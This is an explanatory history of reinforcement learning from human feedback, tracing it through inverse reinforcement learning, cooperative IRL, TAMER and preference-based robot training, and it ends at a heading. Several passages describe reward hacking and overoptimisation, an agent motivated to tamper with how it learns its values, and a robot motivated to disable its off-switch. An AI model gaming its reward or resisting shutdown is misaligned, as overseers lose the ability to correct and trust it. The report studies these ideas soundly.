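# Safety researchers and the origins of learning from human feedback

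## How learning from human feedback works, and what is disputed about its origin

Learning from human feedback is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a goal written by a programmer. Researchers usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained with the method. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI often cite RLHF as something their own community built before the rest of the industry cared. Others trace it to academic research that predates that community's work on it, or further back, to economics and control theory.

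### Agents, policies and reward functions

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot, repeatedly receives an observation from its surroundings and responds with an action. The part of the agent that chooses the actions is called the policy. A reward function scores the agent's behaviour with a number, which is the agent's only information about what its designer wants. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total score.

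A reward function for chess is easy to write because it can give one point for a win and none for a loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that has to clean a table. Its reward must be calculated from the robot's sensor data, and no sensor measures cleanliness. If the designer awards a point for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the table, the robot can collect all the points by sweeping the plates onto the floor or by covering the lens. The designer can add penalties for breakage and for covering the lens, but cannot know when the list of penalties is complete.

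*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a further difficulty. If the robot earns a reward only when the whole table is clean, it will almost never earn one by accident, so it has little to learn from. Designers therefore add points for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. But the agent can then collect these points without finishing the job. The survey mentions agents that did this, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The usual term for such behaviour is reward hacking.

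### The basic loop

RLHF relies on people's ability to judge results they couldn't define with a rule. For example, someone who couldn't write a rule for a clean table can still pick the better of two attempts to clean one. In RLHF, a person compares two samples of the policy's behaviour and chooses between them. A neural network, the reward model, is trained to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to get high scores from the reward model, which replaces the hand-written reward function. People can compare the improved policy's behaviour in the same way.

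With a language model, the policy is the model itself, and the two samples are usually two answers to the same request. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe the common method in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. Developers first train a reward model on the pooled comparisons of many paid workers, until it can score any piece of text. They then train the language model to produce text that scores highly.

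People judge only a small sample of the system's behaviour, and the reward model extends their judgement to the rest. This is mainly because having people score everything would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

Raters compare outputs rather than mark them out of ten because people find comparisons easier to make and make them more consistently. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, Nathan Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from ChatGPT and one from Anthropic's Claude, and asks which is better. The question has no correct answer to check against. Most readers would struggle to score either poem out of ten, but they can say which they like more. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that their raters gave more consistent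 comparisons than absolute scores.

The reward model only approximates what people want, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. If developers optimise too hard against the reward model, the score keeps rising while human approval falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is a form of reward hacking in which the policy exploits a learned reward instead of a written one.

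### From comparisons to numbers

To fit the reward model, researchers need a rule that turns two rewards into a prediction about which output a person will choose. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives output A the reward r_A and output B the reward r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

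where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Say A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the formula gives 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The reward model's prediction is that a person would choose A roughly three times in four.

A person then chooses between A and B. The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons. A choice of A widens the gap between the two rewards a little. A choice of B narrows it, with a push about 2.7 times as strong, because the formula had given B a lower probability.

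Only the difference between the rewards matters. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, equal rewards always give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the probability that one player will beat the other. A reward of 2 therefore does not by itself mean that an answer is good. From comparisons alone, a reward model can learn that one bad answer is better than another without learning that both are bad.

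### The difference from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, which people often confuse with RLHF, is another way to shape a language model after its initial training. Someone supplies example answers, and the model trains to imitate them. *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a series of notes by an Anthropic researcher, gives the example of a user who asks for a joke and an answer that refuses to engage in humour. Training raises the probability of the words in that answer, given that request. Marks warns that it should not do the same for the user's words, since the aim is a model that replies to users rather than imitating them.

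Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, without comparisons, a reward model or the model's own attempts. It requires someone who can produce a good answer, whereas RLHF only requires someone who can recognise one. This difference matters for tasks that people cannot do themselves, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, but it also matters for language. A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post in which Christiano defends his work on the method, argues that RLHF is much more flexible about what a developer can train for, and that good examples for supervised training would have been harder to produce.

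The distinction matters to the history because Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. If he is right, someone could deserve credit for inventing RLHF but not for causing the chatbot boom, or the reverse.

### The safety community, and what counts as safety-motivated

From about 2014 to 2017 the AI safety community was a loose network of people who believed that AI might come to exceed human abilities and do catastrophic harm if its goals were wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made this argument at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, worked on mathematical theory, and much of the discussion took place on the web forum LessWrong. The cause had also been taken up by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out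 where money and effort do the most good, and by Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement. Richard Ngo, who joined the AI company DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, gives an insider's history in *What just happened?* (August 2026). By his account the network reached well into the AI companies. Shane Legg had given talks warning about the risks before he co-founded DeepMind. Dario Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Ngo sees as an early step from theory towards experiments. A less friendly essay in the online publication Reboot describes "a small but vocal group of AI practitioners and academics" with a broader coalition of effective altruists around it.

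The term "safety researcher" is vague, so the claim that safety researchers built learning from human feedback needs a test. This report counts work as safety-motivated if the researchers stated at the time that a main purpose was to prevent harm from advanced AI. The best evidence is the paper itself, or what the researchers published around the same time. Christiano and colleagues, for example, tied the difficulty of writing reward functions to "concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". The make-up of the team and the source of its funding are weaker evidence, because a company can employ people worried about AI for its own reasons. Recollections from after 2022 are the weakest evidence, because by then people knew how the method had turned out, and some had reputations that depended on how people told its history.

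John Schulman's case shows why the test is necessary, because different parts of his work support different sides of the dispute. He worked at OpenAI from its beginning, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and led the team that Christiano believes built ChatGPT. Ngo describes him as sympathetic to safety but mainly a reinforcement learning researcher. But the commenter who replied to Christiano does not accept Schulman as evidence that others would have built the method anyway, "given the safety motivation by John".

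Ngo recalls Schulman arguing that WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the internet, was a safety project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Ngo also describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The test can establish what researchers said they were doing, but even when they were sincere, the documents will often not be enough to establish whether the stated reason was the one that drove them.

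### Who gets the credit

The boldest claim comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. His essay "In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism" (November 2023) lists RLHF, "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT", among the things the movement had developed. He used a generous rule, counting an achievement if effective altruists had either paid for it or done the work. He also admitted that he was "slightly conflating" effective altruism with neighbouring groups, including people worried about AI. His claim is therefore about who did the work and does not address its counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what others would have done without them. When Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter agreed that the movement had done some very good things but found the case that it had been good for the world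 overall unconvincing.

Institutions tend to credit one man, Paul Christiano, for RLHF. NIST, the US government's standards agency, states that he "pioneered" work on RLHF and calls it a foundational safety technique. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, credits him in its biography *Paul Christiano* with leading the research for the 2017 paper. Neither source is disinterested, because NIST was introducing Christiano as head of safety at its own AI institute and METR began as a project of the research centre he founded. TIME magazine, which has less at stake, calls him "one of its principal architects", implying that there were others.

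Academic accounts start earlier. Kaufmann and colleagues write that modern RLHF "has its origin in the setting of preference-based reinforcement learning", which trains agents on rankings instead of numerical rewards, and they credit two groups with introducing it independently in 2011. By their account, the name RLHF came about a decade later and at first referred to the same idea. Lambert and colleagues go back much further, to seventeenth-century writing on decisions, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and the mathematics of optimal control. This longer ancestry challenges the safety community's claim less than it seems to, because Bentham's idea that everything in life could be weighed is a background assumption of RLHF, not a method for training a chatbot. Lambert also gives the community some credit. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, he writes that preferences became central to the method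 as "the alignment community looked to optimize for complicated objectives". Alignment is the field's word for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Christiano and colleagues claimed less for their work than their admirers later did. They wrote in 2017 that others had already considered the basic approach of learning a reward function from human feedback and then training against it, and they named the earlier papers that their algorithm followed. They claimed to have scaled this approach up to deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "RLHF" means. Academics did it first if the term means training an agent on people's comparisons, but the 2017 team has a much stronger claim if it means doing so with large neural networks and a practical amount of human feedback.

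Ngo accepts that safety researchers did the work, but criticizes them for it. He sees little difference between the papers that applied RLHF to language models and "what a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing", meaning someone who wanted only to make AI more powerful and saw what was coming. One of Alexander's readers had raised a similar worry in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, asking whether discovering RLHF had increased or reduced the danger from AI.

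### Three things to foresee

People who praise safety researchers and people who blame them both assume that the researchers foresaw something, but the researchers could have foreseen different things. One is the problem that hand-written reward functions would fail, and that the failures would become more dangerous as AI systems became more capable. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work on reward shaping from 1999, so reinforcement learning specialists knew well before 2014 that rewards are hard to design. Credit for foreseeing the problem therefore depends on the warning about more capable systems and when it was made.

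Someone who foresaw the method would have expected, before the experiments, that a reward model fitted to a modest number of human judgements could train large neural networks. Evidence of this would be a dated proposal, along with signs that other researchers at the time doubted the idea or had not thought of it. Earlier experiments on small problems reduce the credit for foreseeing it but do not remove it, since many techniques work only on small problems.

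Foreseeing the commercial payoff would mean expecting the same training to turn a language model into a product used by millions of people. A researcher could be right about the problem and the method and still not foresee ChatGPT. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 of a step towards "practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks", which shows that they expected the method to be useful. That is a much weaker expectation than predicting a chatbot that would draw billions of dollars into the industry.

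## Inverse reinforcement learning, 1998–2016

The idea of learning a reward function instead of writing one predates the safety community's interest in it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward function, whereas IRL looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Control theorists already knew a version of the problem, since Rudolf Kalman had asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could work out what it was optimising.

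Russell's interest was partly scientific. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he suggested that IRL could help build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell turned his 1998 proposal into working methods in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Its abstract names two uses: "apprenticeship learning to acquire skilled behavior", in which a machine learns a task from an expert, and "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system", such as an animal. Neither use concerns preventing harm from advanced AI, so these stated motives don't make the work safety-motivated.

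Safety was not a stated motive for the next wave of papers either. Ramachandran and Amir published a probabilistic version of IRL in 2007, and their stated reasons were apprenticeship learning and preference elicitation (finding out what someone wants).

### From behaviour to a reward

In the simplest case Ng and Russell treated, the researcher knows the agent's whole policy and where each action leads, and assumes the policy is optimal. The output is one number for each state, or situation the agent can be in.

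In a simple example, a robot can step left or right on each turn along a row of three rooms, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. If it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. An observer sees that it always steps right. If being in room 3 gives a reward of 1 per turn, the other rooms give none, and each turn of delay halves a reward's value, then room 3 has a value of 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2. Room 2 is one step away, so its value is 1, and the value of room 1 is 0.5. Stepping right always leads to the more valuable room, so this reward explains the behaviour.

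Ng and Russell proved a general test for whether a reward explains a policy. The observed action a₁ is optimal in every state if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one per state, and γ is the discount for delay, which is ½ in the example. P_a₁ and P_a are tables of the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state for an agent that sticks to the observed policy, which here is 0.5, 1 and 2. The first bracket compares where the two actions lead. In room 2, stepping right leads to a value of 2 and stepping left to 0.5, a gap of 1.5. The gaps in rooms 1 and 3 are 0.5 and 1. The reward satisfies the condition because no gap is negative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives the condition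 by cancelling the reward for the current state, which the agent receives whichever action it picks.

### Too many rewards fit

A reward of zero in every room passes the test, because every room then has a value of zero and every gap is zero. It would also pass if the robot always stepped left or wandered at random, since it makes every behaviour optimal and so explains none of them. A reward of 1 in every room has the same effect. Less trivially, the robot may care only about staying out of room 1, which would also fit its behaviour.

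Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They addressed it by looking for the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, while keeping the rewards small. A linear programme, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within fixed limits, can find this reward. For the three rooms, it maximises the sum of the gaps minus a penalty times the total size of the rewards, ignoring minus signs. The rewards need a cap, since otherwise scaling them up could widen the gaps without limit. The table limits each reward to between −1 and 1 and uses a penalty of 2.5.

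| Rewards for rooms 1, 2, 3 | Sum of gaps | Total size | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, −1, 1 | 6 | 3 | −1.5 |

The programme picks a reward for room 3 alone, which is what most people would guess. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, explains that the penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. But with no penalty the programme picks the last row, and with a penalty of 4 it picks the all-zero reward. The preference for a simple answer comes from the researchers, not from the robot's behaviour. Ng and Russell described their selection rules as heuristics.

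They also gave a method for the more realistic case where the researcher has only recordings of the behaviour. The method alternates between finding a reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far and training a new policy on that reward.

### Apprenticeship learning

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, by then both at Stanford, developed this loop into a way of teaching machines. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and much else. Both researchers could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the weight of each consideration. Engineers in industry had told them of similar trouble, and Abbeel and Ng saw the difficulty of specifying rewards by hand as "a significant barrier" to wider use of reinforcement learning.

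Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right lane or having just hit another car. A policy's total reward then depends only on the weights and how much of each feature it accumulates. If the machine's feature totals match the expert's, it does as well as the expert under any weights, including the unknown true ones. They proved that their algorithm finishes after a limited number of rounds, and they stressed that it can match the expert's performance without finding the expert's true reward.

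Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes. The driver avoided collisions in the "nice" style and hit as many cars as possible in the "nasty" style. The algorithm imitated all five. In the rewards it learned, collisions had a negative weight for nice driving and a large positive weight for nasty driving. The algorithm succeeded by the paper's standards, but the result also shows that learning a reward from people doesn't make a machine safe, because the machine picks up whatever the demonstrator was trying to do.

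### Value learning and Russell's change of motive

Safety writers reached a similar idea from a different direction. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey began from the theory of an intelligence explosion, in which a very capable AI repeatedly improves itself. What happened to people afterwards would depend on the AI's goals. Dewey argued that an agent built by reinforcement learning would aim to maximise its expected rewards, a goal that "does not match with human goals". He proposed instead an agent that doesn't know the correct utility function, the rule for scoring how good each outcome is. According to *Value learning*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, the agent gives every possible utility function a probability based on its experience so far, and can then work out an action's expected value across all of them.

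Bostrom took up value learning in *Superintelligence*. A reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 21*, describes an agent that starts with probabilities over possible worlds and over which values are correct in each, and acts to get the best result on average. In both versions, the agent is meant to improve its understanding of human values as it goes. But both describe ideal agents and leave open how a real machine would get evidence about values. Armstrong (2015), a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, studied another difficulty, which is that an agent can have a motive to interfere with how it learns its values, for instance to end up with values that are easier to satisfy.

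IRL offered an answer to the question of evidence, and Russell was best placed to supply it. By his own account, his view of what AI was for changed during a sabbatical in Paris. *AI and uncertainty*, a magazine article, recounts that he was listening to a choral piece by Samuel Barber when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. This is a later recollection, but his publications from 2014 confirm the change. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective covers only some of the things that matter will often push the others to extreme values. The table-cleaning robot that sweeps the plates onto the floor is an example. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," he wrote. He soon warned that powerful machines with the wrong values might end the human species, and suggested a form of IRL as one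 possible remedy.

The two lines of research then came together. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out research meant to keep AI beneficial. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and *Stuart J. Russell*, a biographical entry, lists Abbeel among the center's principal investigators. At a Future of Life Institute conference, Russell (2017) summed up the programme, which gave his 1998 technique a new purpose, in three ideas: a robot's only objective should be to realise human values, it should begin uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

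### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The main technical result of this turn was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), introduced by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The paper pointed out two flaws in using plain IRL to give a machine human values. First, the robot may adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. Second, IRL assumes the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, which is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee while the robot looks on teaches it less than someone who explains the steps, points out the spare coffee and lets the robot try.

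Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the problem as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible reward functions and revises them as it watches the human act. Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone programming either activity as a goal.

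"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) gives the example of a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Acting alone, the human would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as an expert demonstration concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which brings the total value to 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are equally good and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains about 4 overall. Demonstrating expert behaviour is therefore not always the best way to teach,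 even when the learner assumes the demonstrator is an expert.

In a second test, the human steered a robot around a grid while the robot tried to infer which areas were valuable. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the teaching demonstrations led to better results on every measure. The "human" in these trials was an algorithm, so they show what an ideal teacher would do rather than what people do. Solving the game also took a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later reduced the computation by an exponential factor, but the "non-trivial problems" they reported reaching were still far from language models.

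Unlike the 1998 and 2000 work, CIRL counts as safety-motivated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines given the wrong purpose, and cited Bostrom on the long-term stakes for humanity. They also wanted better self-driving cars and personal assistants. Their funders included the US military's research agency, DARPA, and the Future of Life Institute.

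Russell used the game to make another safety argument in slides for a talk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off-switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If the robot is instead unsure of the objective, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, since a human would press it only to get a better outcome.

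### What carried over to human feedback

RLHF follows the same basic plan as IRL, inferring a reward function from people and then training a policy on it. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm already alternated between those two steps. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital, a website used by safety researchers, describes that algorithm as very similar to its author's own proposal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers CIRL and the 2017 work on human preferences under one heading, "reward learning". A news item from the Santa Fe Institute treats a backflip trained by human feedback as an example of IRL.

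Some versions of IRL assume that the expert is imperfect and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that RLHF uses for comparisons. That formula is much older than IRL, so RLHF's developers didn't need IRL to find it.

The ideas safety researchers had added by 2016 carried over less well to RLHF. The central change in CIRL was that the robot remains uncertain about its objective and keeps learning from the human. A chatbot trained with RLHF in the common way treats its reward model's score as the objective, so the off-switch argument doesn't apply to it. RLHF did use IRL's idea of learning the reward, but that idea came from work with scientific and engineering motives.

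IRL also had practical limits that kept it from becoming RLHF. Abbeel and Ng's method required researchers to choose the features in advance, and CIRL needed a small set of possible reward functions. The main limit was that IRL learned from demonstrations. It could match a good driver, but it was of little use for tasks that people can judge but not perform, such as The Gradient's example of controlling a simulated running body. Other academics were already training agents on human ratings and rankings rather than demonstrations.

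## Training agents on human ratings and rankings before 2017

People were rewarding machines by hand well before anyone trained a neural network on human choices. Some researchers taught robotic dogs with a clicker, as trainers do with real dogs. Others built Cobot, a software character that learned from the reactions of members of the online community LambdaMOO. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) pointed out that Cobot used feedback as an ordinary reward and did not learn to predict it. Their own method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), trained an agent to predict the feedback.

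### TAMER

In TAMER a person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent repeats a short loop:

1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since its last move. If not, it skips to step 3, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.
2. It compares the feedback with what its model had predicted, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
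3. It predicts the trainer's approval for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The model was a weighted sum of features. Suppose a Tetris agent tracks only cleared lines and holes, and both weights start at zero, so the model predicts 0 for every move. The agent drops a piece that clears one line but leaves two holes. The trainer disapproves, which counts as −1, so the error is −1. If each update changes a weight by 0.1 times the error times the feature, the weight for lines becomes −0.1 and the weight for holes becomes −0.2. The trainer objected only to the holes, but the model now also rates clearing lines slightly negatively, and the trainer's later key presses have to correct that.

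Knox and Stone also tried Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each action. They therefore assumed that a trainer pressing a key was responding to what the car did 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit evenly over that period. If a step has just ended when the trainer presses the key, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

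TAMER's model closely resembles the reward model in RLHF, but the agent uses it only to maximise the approval it expects for its next action. It doesn't maximise total reward over time, as reinforcement learning does, so it doesn't have to work out which earlier action led to a later reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects before pressing the key.

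Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris agents and 19 used it to train Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. Knox and Stone told Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of experiment. By the third game, the trainers' agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the four other methods in the comparison had reached five lines or none. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The best of the other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. On Mountain Car, TAMER beat an ordinary reinforcement learning agent for the first five attempts, after which the ordinary agent caught up.

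The stated aims were to reduce costly trials and to let people without technical training teach machines. Knox and Stone did raise a safety concern, that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. But this concern was about accidents during training rather than advanced AI with the wrong goals, so the work doesn't count as safety-motivated.

### Ranking a robot's behaviour

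TAMER's trainers gave approval or disapproval. In France, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag used rankings because they wanted to train swarms of small robots. A swarm's goal is collective, so nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get, and a person can hardly demonstrate what one robot among many should do. A person can still rank the robots' attempts, and their method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) needed only these rankings from the expert.

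The robot demonstrates a behaviour, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot then fits a scoring function to the rankings and searches for a behaviour that scores higher, which it demonstrates next. To describe a behaviour, the method groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into typical situations and records the fraction of time the robot spent in each. The score is a weighted sum of these fractions.

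For example, suppose there are only two situations, "against a wall" and "in the open". Behaviour A spends 80% of its time against a wall and B spends 30%, and the expert prefers B. The method looks for the smallest weights that put B ahead of A by at least 1. If we ignore the allowance it makes for inconsistent rankings, these are −1 for the wall and +1 for the open. A then scores −0.6 and B scores 0.4. A new behaviour that spends 10% of its time against a wall would score 0.8, so the robot can identify it as promising before the expert has seen it.

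Learning a score from an expert's rankings means the expert has to judge far fewer behaviours. In one experiment, a robot with eight short-range infrared sensors had to cross a maze. It tried 70 variations of its policy, a small neural network, for each behaviour it showed the expert. It reached the target after showing the expert 39 behaviours on average, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings directly without a learned score. In a second experiment, where two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score made the search about ten times faster.

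The evidence for Akrour and colleagues' method has some weaknesses. On a simple grid, a search that ignored the expert and just looked for new behaviours found the best policy after about 20 demonstrations, while their method needed about 30. They also ran all their experiments in a simulator, with a program in place of the expert, although they wanted a method that did not depend on simulators.

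### Choosing what to ask

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's next paper, *APRIL* (2012), dealt with which behaviour the robot should show the expert. Many different weightings can fit a handful of rankings, so *APRIL* evaluated each candidate behaviour across all the weightings that fit, assuming the expert would keep the better of the candidate and the best behaviour so far.

Suppose two weightings are equally likely, and the best behaviour so far is worth 2 under both. Candidate X is worth 5 under one and 1 under the other, while candidate Y is worth 3 under both, so X and Y both average 3. But if X turns out to be worth 1, the expert keeps the old behaviour, worth 2. Showing X is therefore worth the average of 5 and 2, or 3.5, while showing Y is worth only 3. The method shows X, and from the expert's answer it also learns more about what the expert wants.

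Akrour and colleagues tested their method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy chose a drug dose each month for a year. The simulated expert preferred whichever treatment ended with the lowest total of tumour size and toxicity. On both tasks, their method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL reached that performance sooner, after two rounds on the cancer task and about seven on Mountain Car, but it started from an expert demonstration, which their method didn't need.

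In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), the same three researchers moved to a physical robot and a human expert. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) then addressed users' ranking errors. It assumed that a user never errs when the gap in quality between two behaviours is large, errs more often as the gap narrows, and chooses at random when the behaviours are equally good. Because the gap a particular user needed to rank without error was unknown, the program allowed for a range of possible values.

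They tested this with simulated users and found that a program that underestimated the user's competence made the user err more often. It learned more slowly and therefore kept showing poor behaviours, which are harder to tell apart. Overall the method needed few rankings:

- two on average to balance a pole on a cart
- about 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright
- 10 to teach a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, to reach a target position such as a raised hand, and 24 in a version with more possible positions

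Akrour and colleagues presented this as a new way of programming. They did not specify who ranked the Nao's attempts.

### Ranking actions and comparing clips

Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, ranked single actions instead of whole behaviours. In a given situation, their method tries each action in turn, follows the current policy to the end and compares the results. A ranking algorithm then learns which actions tend to do best, and the new policy takes those. There is no reward model, and no person takes part. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, objected that the method relied on knowing the reward function.

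The group set out the formal framework in a journal article in 2012. Akrour and colleagues explain the reason for it with a medical example. A designer who has to give a number to a patient's death will choose it more or less arbitrarily, and can only find out how it affects the treatment policy by trial and error. With rankings, the designer doesn't need such a number and can place survival above death without saying how much better it is.

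Wilson and colleagues, at Oregon State University, came closest to the way RLHF collects comparisons. They wanted to teach complex robots that people cannot easily operate. They had an expert compare two short clips that began from the same situation, because they thought short clips were easier to judge than the long demonstrations in Akrour's 2011 paper. The clips lasted 10 steps, except in a bicycle simulation, where they lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding.

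They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do. With the amount of noise they assumed, the expert picks a clip that is closer by 1 unit 84% of the time, and one that is closer by 2 units 98% of the time. The curve relating this difference to the expert's choice is similar to the Bradley–Terry formula's. After each answer, the program updates the probability it assigns to each possible target policy.

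Wilson and colleagues tested two ways for the learning program to choose its questions to the expert. One drew two still-plausible policies and asked about them if they behaved differently enough. The other, which took more computing, considered many possible pairs and picked the one whose answer should change its estimate of the expert's policy the most. On four standard test problems, choosing questions in these ways could be much more efficient than asking at random. The expert was again a program, built around a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand.

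### Preferences in dialogue

Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, applied the idea to conversation in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*. Their systems used reinforcement learning to decide how to carry on a dialogue, and they too found it hard to set an appropriate reward function. They started from annotators' ratings of whole dialogues, turned the ratings into pairwise preferences and estimated a reward function from those. This work on language came five years before Christiano and colleagues published on preferences, but the reward guided the control of the dialogue in systems far simpler than a language model that writes its own text.

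The table compares these projects with the features that people now associate with RLHF.

| Work | Comparisons | Learned reward model | Active choice of queries | Real human raters | Neural reward model | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | No, key presses | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2011, and the 2012 framework | Yes, of actions | No | No | No | No | No |
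| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Yes | No, a target policy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012 | Yes, from ratings | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly simulated | No | No |

By 2012, these projects together had every feature except a neural reward model, but none had more than four. Their stated motivations were robotics, medicine, dialogue and easier programming, so none passes the test for safety-motivated work.

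### Whom the surveys credit

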